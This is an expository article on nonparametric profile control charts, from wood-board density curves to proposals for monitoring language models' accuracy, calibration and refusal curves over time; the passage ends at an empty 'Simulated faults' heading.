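# Nonparametric profile control charts and the detection of shifts in AI system outputs

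## Control charts, response curves and the case for using them on AI

A control chart is a graph of a repeated measurement over time, with limits calculated from the process's past behaviour. A point beyond a limit raises an alarm that the process may have changed and that somebody should find out why. Profile control charts track whole curves instead of single numbers, such as the density of a wooden board at each depth below its surface. Nonparametric profile charts do not assume a formula for the curve, and some do not assume a distribution for the measurement noise either. Engineers and statisticians developed these tools for factories. Some statisticians now propose control charts for AI systems, because a system's answers can shift after its release.

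Walter Shewhart drew the first control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in May 1924, in a memorandum to his supervisor, George Edwards. The chart tracked the percentage of defective apparatus of a given type. Its stated purpose, which Hunter reproduces in *The First Control Chart*, was to indicate whether the observed variations in that percentage were significant. Manufacturers had been adding variation by adjusting their processes in reaction to bad units, and the chart addressed this problem by giving them a rule for when not to adjust.

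### Limits, causes and false alarms

Suppose a factory makes boards from wood chips and resin and weighs one every hour. When nothing is wrong, the weights average 20 kg with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The control chart has a centre line at 20 kg and control limits at 19.7 and 20.3 kg, three standard deviations to either side. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this spacing as the American custom. A board of 20.2 kg needs no action, because many small influences, such as differences between wood chips and a slight wobble in the scale, add up to ordinary variation, which statisticians attribute to chance or common causes. At 20.4 kg, chance is an unlikely explanation, so an engineer looks for a special cause, such as a worn part or a new resin supplier.

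A process is in control as long as it varies only in the ways it did during normal operation, but it may still be bad or unsafe. A buyer who needs boards between 19.9 and 20.1 kg would have to reject about a third of this factory's output even while the chart raised no alarm. Another buyer, content with anything from 19 to 21 kg, would accept the 20.4 kg board that did set off the alarm. The buyers' bounds are specification limits, which come from what users need, whereas control limits come from past variation. Engineers compare the two with capability indices. Maleki, Amiri and Castagliola's *An overview on recent profile monitoring papers (2008–2018)* gives the simplest index as the distance between the specification limits divided by six standard deviations, which is about 0.33 for the first buyer and 3.3 for the second. Likewise, a language model that has always got a tenth of its answers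 wrong is in control if its error rate stays the same.

The figures of 20 kg and 0.1 kg come from Phase I, in which the engineer collects past measurements, discards those from periods of known trouble, estimates the typical value and the spread, and sets the limits. In Phase II the engineer judges each new measurement against those limits. Phase II therefore depends on the assumption that the Phase I data show the process running as it should.

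Some false alarms are unavoidable. If the weights follow a normal distribution, an in-control board falls outside the three-sigma limits with probability 0.0027. This probability is the false-alarm rate; write it α. The more tangible figure is the in-control average run length, or ARL0, the mean number of in-control items charted up to and including the first false alarm. The items can be single weights or whole curves. If they are independent of one another, the formula takes one line. One item always goes on the chart; with probability 1 − α it raises no alarm, and the wait starts afresh. So

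ARL0 = 1 + (1 − α) × ARL0, which gives ARL0 = 1/α.

A false-alarm rate of 0.005 means an ARL0 of 200, and the three-sigma rate of 0.0027 means about 370. With one curve a day, a rate of 0.005 leads to one needless investigation every 200 days on average. Run lengths vary widely around that average. The chance of a false alarm is almost 10% within the first 20 curves and just over 50% within the first 139.

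That derivation relies on independence, but many charts pool old data with new, which makes successive values of the charted statistic correlated. In *Nonparametric Control Chart for Monitoring Profiles Using Change Point Formulation*, Zou, Qiu and Hawkins (2009) preserve the relation for such a chart by choosing each limit so that the probability of an alarm, given that none has occurred yet, equals α. They also use 200 as their example.

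Wider limits give fewer false alarms but slower detection. Suppose the mean board weight rises to 20.1 kg and stays there. Each board then has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so the chart takes 44 boards on average to signal. An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, detects small lasting shifts faster. It replaces the latest value X with a running average, E(new) = λX + (1 − λ)E(old), where λ lies between 0 and 1 and recent values get more weight. With λ = 0.2 and independent weights, the standard deviation of E settles at a third of that for single boards, and the three-sigma limits tighten to 19.9 and 20.1 kg. The same shift in mean weight now brings the running average up to the upper limit.

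### From a number to a curve

A profile is a response measured at many values of one or more explanatory variables and treated as one curve or surface. *Profile control charts based on nonparametric L-1 regression methods* (Wei, Zhao and Lin, 2012) analyses a data set in which a laser device measures the density of a wooden board at 314 depths, 0.002 inch apart. Those 314 readings, plotted against depth, form one profile.

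A chart of a particleboard's average density can miss a change in how density varies with depth. If one board has densities of 60, 40 and 60 (in some unit) at the top, centre and bottom, and another has 55, 50 and 55, both average 53.3 and the chart shows two identical points. Colosimo, Meneses and Semeraro (2015), in *On the effectiveness of profile monitoring to enhance functional performance of particleboards*, explain that the amount and state of the material laid down before pressing determine a board's average density, while the hot press mainly determines how density varies with depth. In real production, a fault in the press can therefore easily change that variation without changing the average.

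The shape of the density curve also matters to whoever uses the board. Colosimo and colleagues measured 100 panels and related two kinds of strength to the coefficients of each panel's curve. These were the load needed to pull the panel apart at right angles to its face and the load needed to tear off its surface. Both were linked to the central part of the curve. This regression is weaker evidence than an experiment that deliberately varied the shape, but it supports their conclusion that the curve deserves monitoring.

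Woodall (2007), in *Current research on profile monitoring*, defines the field as the use of control charts where a functional relationship characterises quality. He counts the pressure inside an airbag as a function of time since deployment as a profile, because every test produces a new curve with its own time axis, but he treats a single measurement repeated through the year as a time series. By the same rule, a language model's accuracy measured once a day is a time series, while its accuracy at ten prompt lengths, measured every day, gives one profile a day.

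When the data are curves, Phase I produces a typical in-control curve as the reference, and Phase II charts some measure of each new curve's distance from it. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (Centofanti, 2025) gives an example from shipping. The Phase I data are 144 past voyages of a ferry, each with curves for emissions, speed and wind, and Phase II checks 50 later voyages on the same route.

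Whoever sets up a chart must also decide how much variation between whole curves counts as ordinary, which Woodall lists among the important issues in the field. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (Iguchi, Stewart and Chicken, 2025) treats the in-control state as a class of curves, illustrated by a sine wave whose height varies at random from one observation to the next. A curve can then lie far from the average and still be in control, provided its points move together in the usual way.

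Profile monitoring is young by the standards of quality control. About two-thirds of the fifty or so papers in Woodall's review dated from 2006 or 2007 or were still awaiting publication. Maleki and colleagues found 195 journal papers for 2008 to 2018. But Centofanti writes that methods which treat profiles as smooth functions are still adopted far less than traditional charts, and suspects this is because the literature is scattered and accessible software is scarce. Anyone applying these methods to AI can draw on a large body of theory and simulation, but on less evidence from everyday use.

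### Two meanings of "nonparametric"

The word "nonparametric" causes real confusion here, because two groups of statisticians use it for different things.

Applied to the curve, "nonparametric" means that the model fixes no formula for the curve's shape and instead estimates it from the data, for instance by averaging neighbouring points. A parametric chart might assume a straight line and monitor its slope and intercept. According to Maleki and colleagues, the parametric approach fails when the data do not follow the assumed form, the analyst has specified the wrong form, or the right form is hard to determine.

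When "nonparametric" refers to the noise, it means distribution-free, so a chart's false-alarm rate does not depend on the distribution of the noise. Chakraborti and Graham use the word in this sense in *Nonparametric (Distribution-free) control charts*. The charts they review typically rely on signs and ranks, whose in-control behaviour is the same for every continuous distribution under mild conditions. Such charts generally need more data than parametric ones.

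Many charts that their inventors call nonparametric assume no formula for the curve but still assume a particular distribution for the data. Zou and colleagues point out that an earlier "nonparametric" profile chart, by Zou, Tsung and Wang (2008), assumes normal errors. The method of Iguchi and colleagues makes no specific assumption about the form of the curve but requires the responses to be normal (Gaussian).

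Some charts, including Zou and colleagues' own and Wei and colleagues', fall between the two camps. They assume no particular noise distribution and estimate what they need from Phase I curves. This is a weaker guarantee than being strictly distribution-free. When Wei and colleagues simulated their chart at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, they got 5% with normal noise and 8% with heavier-tailed noise, each give or take two percentage points.

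A wrong assumption about noise can cause far more false alarms than expected. NIST gives the example of a count that averages 0.8 and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. The upper three-sigma limit is 3.48, so a count of four or more raises an alarm, which happens by chance with probability 0.009. The lower limit is below zero, so it never raises one. By the formula above, ARL0 is about 110, whereas an engineer who assumed a normal distribution would expect 370. Scores for AI systems often resemble this count more than they resemble board weights. For example, the number of refusals in a small batch of harmless prompts cannot be negative and is usually zero or one. For AI, the assumption about noise therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as the assumption about shape.

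### Language models as a process to monitor

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. An unchanged model can therefore give different answers to the same prompt. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently of the others, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 3, so a run with 84 correct is still inside three-sigma limits. Like the 20.2 kg board, one odd answer or one poor batch can be ordinary variation rather than a sign that the model has changed.

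The process behind the answers can also change permanently. Users typically reach a hosted model through an endpoint, an address to which their software sends prompts. The operator can update the system without changing this address. An update here means any deliberate change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools, the retrieval sources from which the system fetches documents, or the serving software. Users who aren't told about an update can detect it only from the answers.

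People use "drift" for many kinds of change, including three that should be distinguished. A chatbot that answers tax questions can be affected by all three. Its inputs change when customers ask harder questions as a filing deadline approaches. The system changes when the operator installs a cheaper model. The correct answers change when Parliament raises a tax rate, so an answer that was right yesterday can be wrong today even though the questions and the chatbot are the same. Each of these changes can lower the share of right answers, and a chart of that share looks much the same in all three cases. A probe set, which is a fixed collection of prompts sent to the system on a schedule, removes changes in users' questions from the comparison but not changes in the correct answers.

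Xie (2026) makes the case for treating all this as quality control in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*. Xie observes that a deployed model's interactions depend on one another, because users react to its answers, and retrieved documents and tool results feed into later prompts. Each response is drawn from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the history, as well as on the model, the retrieval system, the rule for choosing tokens and the conditions of deployment. A guarantee of reliability made before release may not hold once the model is in use, so Xie wants the operator to keep asking whether the system's behaviour has changed, as well as whether a given answer is good.

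The procedure is recognisably Shewhart's. The operator turns each completed interaction into a score Z for some property of interest, such as calibration (whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy), safety or task performance. A detection statistic W combines the scores so far, and the alarm time is the first moment t at which

W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b,

where the operator picks the threshold b to control false alarms under a reference regime. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie notes that older research on drift mostly concerned the inputs, or the relation between inputs and correct labels. With language models the list grows to include the model itself, its tools, its sources and the policy that governs refusals.

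Xie's discussion is persuasive about what kind of problem this is, but it contains no experiment to show how well such alarms work on a real model. The monitored quantity is also one score per interaction, whereas a profile chart would follow a whole curve. The simple formula for ARL0 assumed independent curves, so the dependence that Xie stresses makes it less reliable. Fresh runs of a probe set, with no memory of earlier conversations, come closer to independence than live traffic does.

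Profile charts are useful on AI systems only if they can detect shifts in a system's outputs with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and only when there is a baseline to compare with. The baseline may be the harder problem. Xie expects that after a regime change the operator may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them, and an operator who updates often enough could replace the system before Phase I is complete.

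## Choosing a response curve for an AI system

A language model has no natural axis like the depth of a wooden board, so whoever monitors one has to choose what to vary from prompt to prompt and what to score in the answers, and most choices make poor curves.

The curve needs an explanatory variable with a natural order, such as length or difficulty, so that neighbouring points are related. The response should also change smoothly along that order, because many nonparametric charts average neighbouring points, which reduces noise where the response changes gradually but blurs abrupt changes.

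Both the model's outputs and their scoring have to be repeatable enough that an unchanged system gives roughly the same curve each time it is measured. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long inputs, leaves out open-ended summaries because word overlap is a weak guide to quality and scores from a language model judge depend on the judge's version. On a control chart, an update to the judge could look like a change in the system under test.

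Each point also needs enough prompts. If n prompts each succeed independently with probability p, the share of successes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8, that is 0.13 with ten prompts and 0.04 with 100. Ten prompts are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.65.

### Accuracy against context length

Context length, the number of tokens in the input, meets these requirements best. The tester controls it exactly, and accuracy usually falls as it grows. Huang and colleagues measured 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens, usually with 100 test items per length for each kind of task. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of length. Beyond that, some fell sharply. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7's from 30.1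 to 7.0. Some sharp drops may have occurred only because the input exceeded the model's length limit, in which case the test software cut out the middle of the text. A chart should not smooth over sharp drops, whatever their cause.

The slope depends heavily on the task. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports a marked fall on the HotpotQA question set and fairly stable accuracy on SQuAD. Tasks can also differ this much within one model. When Huang and colleagues extended the range from 128,000 to one million tokens, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 on learning from examples in the prompt. A chart built on learning from examples would not have shown the fall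 in retrieval.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting irrelevant text between the facts and the question, so that only length varied. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems extended to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. This design suits a probe set because the same questions can appear at every length.

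But Du and colleagues' results also show that a response curve may not be smooth. With blank space as the filler, Claude 3.5 lost 42, 39 and 68 points on a multiple-choice test at 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 added tokens. Gemini lost 11 points on coding problems at 7,500 tokens and only 2 at 30,000. Both models are old, but an operator should still look at the in-control curve before choosing a smoothing method.

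Testing a model on long inputs takes many tokens. The full ATLAS protocol uses about 1.7 billion per model, about 45% of them at the longest length. Measuring accuracy against the length of something the model has to copy takes fewer. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes tests with lists of only 200 to 500 items, with 50 samples per length, in which every model's accuracy fell as the list grew. Accuracy on strings also fell when they contained more repeated parts, so the tester has to hold repetition constant or treat it as a second explanatory variable. Some charts allow a second variable, such as the one Timme, Barrientos and colleagues present in *Nonparametric Multivariate Profile Monitoring Via Tree Ensembles* (2024).

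A length curve would show whether an update truncated long documents or made the model worse at using them. It would miss changes in tone, refusals or any knowledge the questions do not test. The meaning of its horizontal axis can also change. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), frontier models lose little or no accuracy when software frequently compacts their context to keep it short. If an operator adds such a step, the axis still gives the length of what the tester sent, but no longer of what the model read.

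### Success against the time a task takes a person

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, orders tasks by how long they take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the curve that METR fits to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human would take, h is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets the curve's steepness. Human time is closer to economically useful work than context length is, and the curve could show that an agent had lost its ability to carry out long projects while still answering short questions well.

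METR's curve of success rate against task length is a poor choice for a daily chart, however. METR runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but that the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the agent cheated. There are also few tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's original results, objects to large conclusions drawn from just 14 samples. If the true success rate is one half, the observed rate over 14 independent tasks has a standard deviation of 0.13.

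The same critique gives a good reason not to assume a formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take a person one to two hours, but METR's formula put its 50% point at 59 minutes because the model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which lowered the fitted curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaces the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. On that curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and is close to linear in log time elsewhere. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes a jump in success at about one minute, where one collection of tasks gives way to another, so the data are not perfectly smooth either.

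Even a well-measured curve of this kind does not show what caused a change. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure in each minute of work and the other half carry 10%, and that the risk never changes within a task. The average risk starts at 5.5% a minute. After an hour, almost all the attempts still going are at the easier tasks, so the average is close to 1%. The pooled curve makes the agent look more reliable the longer it works, although the risk does not fall within any individual task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that the same curve can arise from risks that fall, stay constant or rise within a task. An operator therefore cannot tell from a shift in the curve whether the agent has begun to fail late in its work or whether certain tasks have become harder for it.

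The tasks are also becoming too easy for the best agents. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If an agent succeeds at nearly everything, its curve is flat near one and can show a decline but no further improvement.

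### Accuracy against stated confidence

A tester can ask the system for a probability with each answer, group the answers by that probability and plot the share of correct answers in each group against the probability. For a well-calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, estimated such a curve for a neural network that sorts images into vehicles and animals. They model the true probability at stated confidence x as

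g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ),

which is the diagonal when δ and γ both equal 1. On 10,000 test images they estimated δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17. By this formula, when the network was 99% confident that it saw a vehicle, the actual chance was only about 66%.

A calibration curve can show a change that accuracy alone does not. If a model stays 80% accurate but its stated confidence rises to 95%, its accuracy chart stays flat while its calibration curve drops well below the diagonal. The curve can also miss a change, which is more worrying in monitoring. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and stated confidence falls with it, the points move along the diagonal and the curve still looks perfect. An operator who charts calibration should also chart accuracy.

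The model, not the tester, determines where each answer falls on the horizontal axis, so some groups may contain few answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers come with a confidence of 95%, the other nine or ten groups share the remaining 100. This is a risk with language models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) found "blanket confidence" in five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all six parts of a test of self-monitoring. It tested each model only once, so the repeatability of those profiles is unknown.

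### Refusal against severity of request

The remaining candidate is the share of requests that a model refuses at each grade of severity, from harmless to plainly dangerous. Xie lists refusal behaviour among the things to monitor but does not measure this curve, and neither does any other study named in this section. An operator would therefore have to establish the curve's shape and noise before building a chart.

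A profile chart could detect some shifts that a chart of the average could not. Suppose a model refuses 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100% of requests at five grades, from harmless to most dangerous, and after an update refuses 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90%. The average is 50% both times, but the updated model refuses a tenth of the harmless requests and complies with a tenth of the most dangerous ones.

The weak point of this curve is the severity axis, because severity has no natural unit. People have to grade the requests, and they may disagree about whether a question on lock-picking is worse than one on medication doses. Refusals may also jump from almost none to almost all between two grades, which leaves little slope to smooth. The curve would miss the change if a model became stricter about chemistry and laxer about fraud at the same grade. It would also miss any change in how much harm the model's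 answers could do when it doesn't refuse.

### Ten context lengths, one curve a day

Context length is the most practical of the four, so it serves as the running example here. Once a day, an operator sends a probe set of 100 questions at each of ten context lengths, which double from 250 to 128,000 tokens. This uses 25.6 million input tokens a day, half of them at the longest length. The probe set cannot detect sharp drops in success rate beyond 128,000 tokens. The made-up success rates below fall from 0.95 to 0.60, and the last row shows a day with a fault at a single length.

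| Context length (thousand tokens) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual success rate | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| With the fault | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

If each point varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.04, independently of the others, the ten-point average has a standard deviation of 0.04/√10, or about 0.0126. The fault lowers this average by 0.15/10 = 0.015, which is only 1.2 standard deviations. If the noise is normal, the average moves at least that far by chance on almost one day in four. But the fault moves the affected point by 0.15/0.04 = 3.75 standard deviations, and any of the ten points would move that far by chance only about once in 570 days.

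The average is better at detecting a small decline everywhere. If all ten points fall by 0.02, each moves by half a standard deviation, which is too little to notice, while the average moves by 1.6 of its own standard deviations. A good profile chart should be sensitive to both kinds of change.

The figure of 0.04 is a simplification. The formula for independent prompts gives 0.022 at a success rate of 0.95 and 0.049 at 0.60. The formula also overstates the variation when the questions are the same every day, because the system always succeeds on some and always fails on others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a system always succeeds on 70 of the 100 questions at one length, always fails on 10 and succeeds half the time on each of the other 20, its success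 rate is still 0.80 but the standard deviation is 0.022. Other run-to-run noise can increase the standard deviation, so the operator has to estimate it from Phase I curves.

Ten points per curve is few for this field. Iguchi and colleagues report that earlier nonparametric methods needed about 100, and they designed their own chart to work with ten.

### Outputs without a natural axis

Many things that people want from a language model have no order. Suppose the probe set consists of 100 unrelated questions, where question 17 concerns tax law and question 18 concerns chess. A chart that treats success against question number as a profile and averages neighbours would mix the two subjects, and renumbering the questions could create or remove an alarm even if every answer stayed the same. A simple remedy is to keep separate scores, such as the share of right answers in each subject.

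For free text, a tester can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) put a fixed set of questions to a group of AI agents at successive times, embed the responses and average the embeddings of repeated responses to each question. The distance between two sets of responses combines the squared differences over all the questions, so the order of the questions does not matter. They then reduce these distances to one number for each time and chart it with Shewhart-type limits. This number can show that the responses have changed, but not whether they have got worse.

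The choice of score involves a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth, which Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, try to escape. A narrow score quickly detects the change it was made for and may miss every other, while a broad one detects more kinds of change, but slowly. Their method keeps revising the score as data arrive. Before each new text, it uses the earlier ones to pick a score f that should be high if the system has changed. The return r is the value of f on the new text minus its average over a calibration sample from normal operation. The charted quantity M starts at zero and follows

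M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr),

where λ is the size of the bet. While nothing has changed, r averages about zero and M grows by about one unit per text on average. It therefore takes at least about 200 texts on average to reach a limit of 200, which keeps ARL0 near or above 200 however cleverly the method picks its scores. The guarantee is approximate because the calibration sample is finite, though 30 texts were enough in their experiments.

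Zhou and colleagues tested scores learned from embeddings and scores based on plain-language concepts proposed by a language model. On three real data sets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive versions detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. Concept scores were fastest when the change involved a few features that could be named. This approach suits free text better than a profile chart does, and its alarms come with a hint about the cause.

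### Direct applications so far

A brief search of preprints found no profile chart, parametric or nonparametric, applied to a language model's outputs. The search did not cover journals or company reports, so one may exist.

The closest work is by Franck and colleagues, among them Woodall, whose definition of profile monitoring the field uses. They monitor the relation between confidence and outcome with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up evidence of miscalibration over time and needs no access to the model's internals. But the system is an image classifier, and the two-parameter formula makes the method parametric. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses EWMA charts to detect when a trained predictor starts to go wrong in one region of its inputs, much as a profile chart looks for a fault in one stretch of a curve. Helm and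 colleagues chart language-model agents, but they use a distance instead of a curve. All the parts of a ten-length chart therefore exist, but there is no evidence yet that they work together on a language model.

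## A chart for location, local shape and overall shape

The ten-length example showed the need for a chart that responds both to a small decline at every length and to a large fault at one length. Wei and colleagues built a chart with this aim for wood boards. It has separate statistics for a change in a curve's height, a local distortion and a change in overall shape. The method assumes little about the noise, and its calculations are mostly medians.

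### The model

Let Y(x) be the density of a board at depth x. For boards from an in-control process, the model is

Y(x) = δ + μ(x) + s(x)e(x).

Here δ is the board's centre, the median of all its readings. Some boards are denser than others, so each has its own δ. The reference curve μ(x) is the same for all boards and gives the typical density at depth x relative to the centre. It is low in the core of the board and high near the faces. The last term is noise. The median of e(x) is zero and the median of |e(x)| is one, so half of the in-control readings at depth x lie within s(x) of δ + μ(x). If the noise is normal, s(x) is 0.6745 standard deviations.

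The noise does not have to be normal or independent from point to point. Two laser readings 0.002 inch apart will deviate from the reference curve in much the same way, and the model allows this as long as the dependence decays exponentially with distance. But the noise must be stationary, meaning e(x) behaves the same way at every depth once s(x) has accounted for the noise's size. The boards must also be independent of one another.

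### Estimating the reference curve

The first step is to find the median of each Phase I board's readings and subtract it from them. (If the readings are unevenly spaced, a weighted median takes its place.) The estimate of the reference curve at depth x is then the number θ that minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ |Yᵢⱼ − δᵢ − θ| K((xᵢⱼ − x)/b),

where the sum runs over every reading j on every board i. The kernel K is a weight that is largest for readings at depth x and falls to zero further away, and the bandwidth b determines how far "further away" is. If all the weights were equal, θ would be the ordinary median. With kernel weights it is a weighted median of the readings near x. Statisticians call this least absolute deviations, or L-1 regression.

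Using neighbouring readings introduces a bias wherever the curve bends. At the bottom of a valley, for example, the neighbours on both sides are higher, so the estimate comes out too high. For a small bandwidth the bias is roughly cb², where c depends on the curve. An estimate with bandwidth √2·b therefore has a bias of 2cb², and the combination

μ̃(x) = 2μ̂(x; b) − μ̂(x; √2·b)

has a bias of 2cb² − 2cb² = 0, apart from smaller terms. This is a jackknife correction.

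Wei and colleagues estimate s(x) by taking the absolute differences between the centred readings and μ̃(x) and smoothing them in the same way, with a second bandwidth and the same correction.

They choose each bandwidth by cross-validation. For each candidate value, they leave out each board in turn, estimate the curve from the others and use it to predict the missing board. They keep the bandwidth with the smallest total absolute error across all boards. Leaving out a whole board makes sense because a single reading would be too easy to predict from its neighbours on the same board. But cross-validation still tends to smooth too little when readings are correlated, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. For the wood boards, it gave bandwidths of 0.015 inch for μ and 0.01 inch for s. If the kernel reaches one bandwidth to either side, each estimate of μ uses about 15 readings per board. In *Profile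 Control Charts*, an earlier conference talk on the method, Lin and Wei (2009) say that finding the best bandwidth takes a lot of computation, but that the method is rather insensitive to the choice.

### Three statistics and their limits

Suppose a new curve arrives in Phase II with median δ*. The statistic for its location is

D = |δ* − m| / r,

where m is the median of the Phase I centres and r is the median of their absolute distances from m. The other two statistics concern shape, so the operator subtracts δ* from the whole curve and calculates a scaled deviation at each point:

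ê(x) = (Y(x) − δ* − μ̃(x)) / s̃(x).

T1 is the largest absolute value of ê(x) along the curve, and T2 is the sum of the absolute values. A narrow spike raises T1 a lot but T2 only a little. A curve that is slightly too flat over most of its length may have no large deviation at any single point, but its many small deviations add up in T2.

Wei and colleagues prove that, as the number of Phase I curves and the number of points per curve grow, T1 approaches an extreme-value distribution and T2 a normal one. For a curve of m points, the variance of T2 is approximately m times

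Var(|e₀|) + 2 Σ Cov(|e₀|, |eₖ|),

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and eₖ is the noise k points away from e₀. This would be awkward to use directly, because the operator would have to estimate every covariance. T1 is harder still. So they calculate D, T1 and T2 for each Phase I curve and take the limits from the upper quantiles of those values, either directly or by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the Phase I curves.

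Each of the three statistics can give a false alarm, so the limits are set together to control the overall rate. All three use the same individual rate α, and the operator picks the largest α for which the share of Phase I curves beyond at least one limit stays below the overall target. With 200 Phase I curves and a target of 5%, at most nine curves may fall beyond one or more limits. If no curve is extreme on more than one of D, T1 and T2, each limit can exclude only three, and α is 1.5%. If the same curves are extreme on all three statistics, each limit can exclude nine, and α is 4.5%. Dividing the target by three would ignore this overlap and make the limits wider than necessary.

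### The wood boards

The data set has 24 boards with 314 readings each. Wei and colleagues set α at 0.03 for each statistic and obtained limits of 2.99 for D, 7.94 for T1 and 663.6 for T2. A different board crossed each limit. Board A6 had an unusually low density throughout, A3 had the strongest local fluctuations, and B6 was "too flat" in its central section.

The limit for T2 shows how strongly the readings on a board depend on one another. If the noise were independent and normal, the absolute value of e(x) would average 1.18 with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the sum over 314 points would average 371 with a standard deviation of about 16. The limit of 663.6 is 18 standard deviations above that average. A limit calculated assuming independence would have flagged many ordinary boards.

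The 97th percentile of 24 values lies between the largest and the second largest, so one board had to cross each limit whatever the data looked like. The three crossings are therefore not evidence that anything was wrong with those boards. Wei and colleagues treat all 24 boards as normal and present the three as a guide to how much deviation is tolerable. The overall rate is 3/24, or about 0.12. In routine use, these limits would raise a false alarm about every eight boards, or every eight days on a daily chart of an AI system.

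Other statisticians have analysed the same data and picked out different boards. Williams, Woodall and Birch, in *Statistical Monitoring of Nonlinear Product and Process Quality Profiles*, fitted a "bathtub" formula with six coefficients to each board and charted how far its coefficients were from the average. The result depended on how they estimated the normal spread of the coefficients. They also smoothed each curve and charted its largest and average distances from the mean curve, measures they credit to researchers at Boeing. These resemble T1 and T2, but without the centring or the division by s(x).

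*Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* (2021) applied an outlier test designed for data with many variables. Wang (2009), in *Profile Monitoring via Oja Data Depth*, ranked the boards by how central each was among the others and identified seven as suspect, two in the first pass and five in the second.

| Analysis | What it compared | Boards singled out |
|---|---|---|
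| Wei and colleagues | D, T1 and T2 | 3, 6, 15 |
| Williams and colleagues | Bathtub coefficients, ordinary estimate of spread | 15 |
| Williams and colleagues | Bathtub coefficients, outlier-resistant estimate of spread | 4, 9, 15, 18, 24 |
| Williams and colleagues | Average distance from the mean curve | 6 |
| Williams and colleagues | Largest distance from the mean curve | None |
| *Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers* | Outlier test at a level of 0.005 | 6 |

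The first row corrects a board number given by Wei and colleagues, who write that A3, A6 and B6 are boards 3, 10 and 15 in the other numbering. If the boards are numbered in order and B6 is the fifteenth, there are nine A boards and A6 must be board 6. Williams and colleagues also describe board 6 as consistently the lowest, which is how Wei and colleagues describe A6. The 10 may be left over from the earlier talk, in which Lin and Wei singled out A6, A3 and B1, since B1 would be board 10. The talk also used a 10% level, and its third limit was 0.88 instead of 663.6, so its third statistic was evidently on a different scale.

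Some of the disagreement is easy to explain. Board 6 is low everywhere but has a fairly ordinary shape, so it stands out in average distance. The smoothing that Williams and colleagues applied may have removed the local fluctuations that made board 3 conspicuous to Wei and colleagues, who calculated T1 from the raw readings. Wei and colleagues also object that the bathtub formula may fit some boards poorly, and that two quite different sets of coefficients can produce almost the same curve. Williams and colleagues argue that charts based on a formula are generally more effective when the formula fits adequately. The board data cannot settle this, because none of the lists of flagged boards could be checked against boards known to be faulty. Simulated data can, at least for the kinds of fault included in the simulation.

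### Simulated faults

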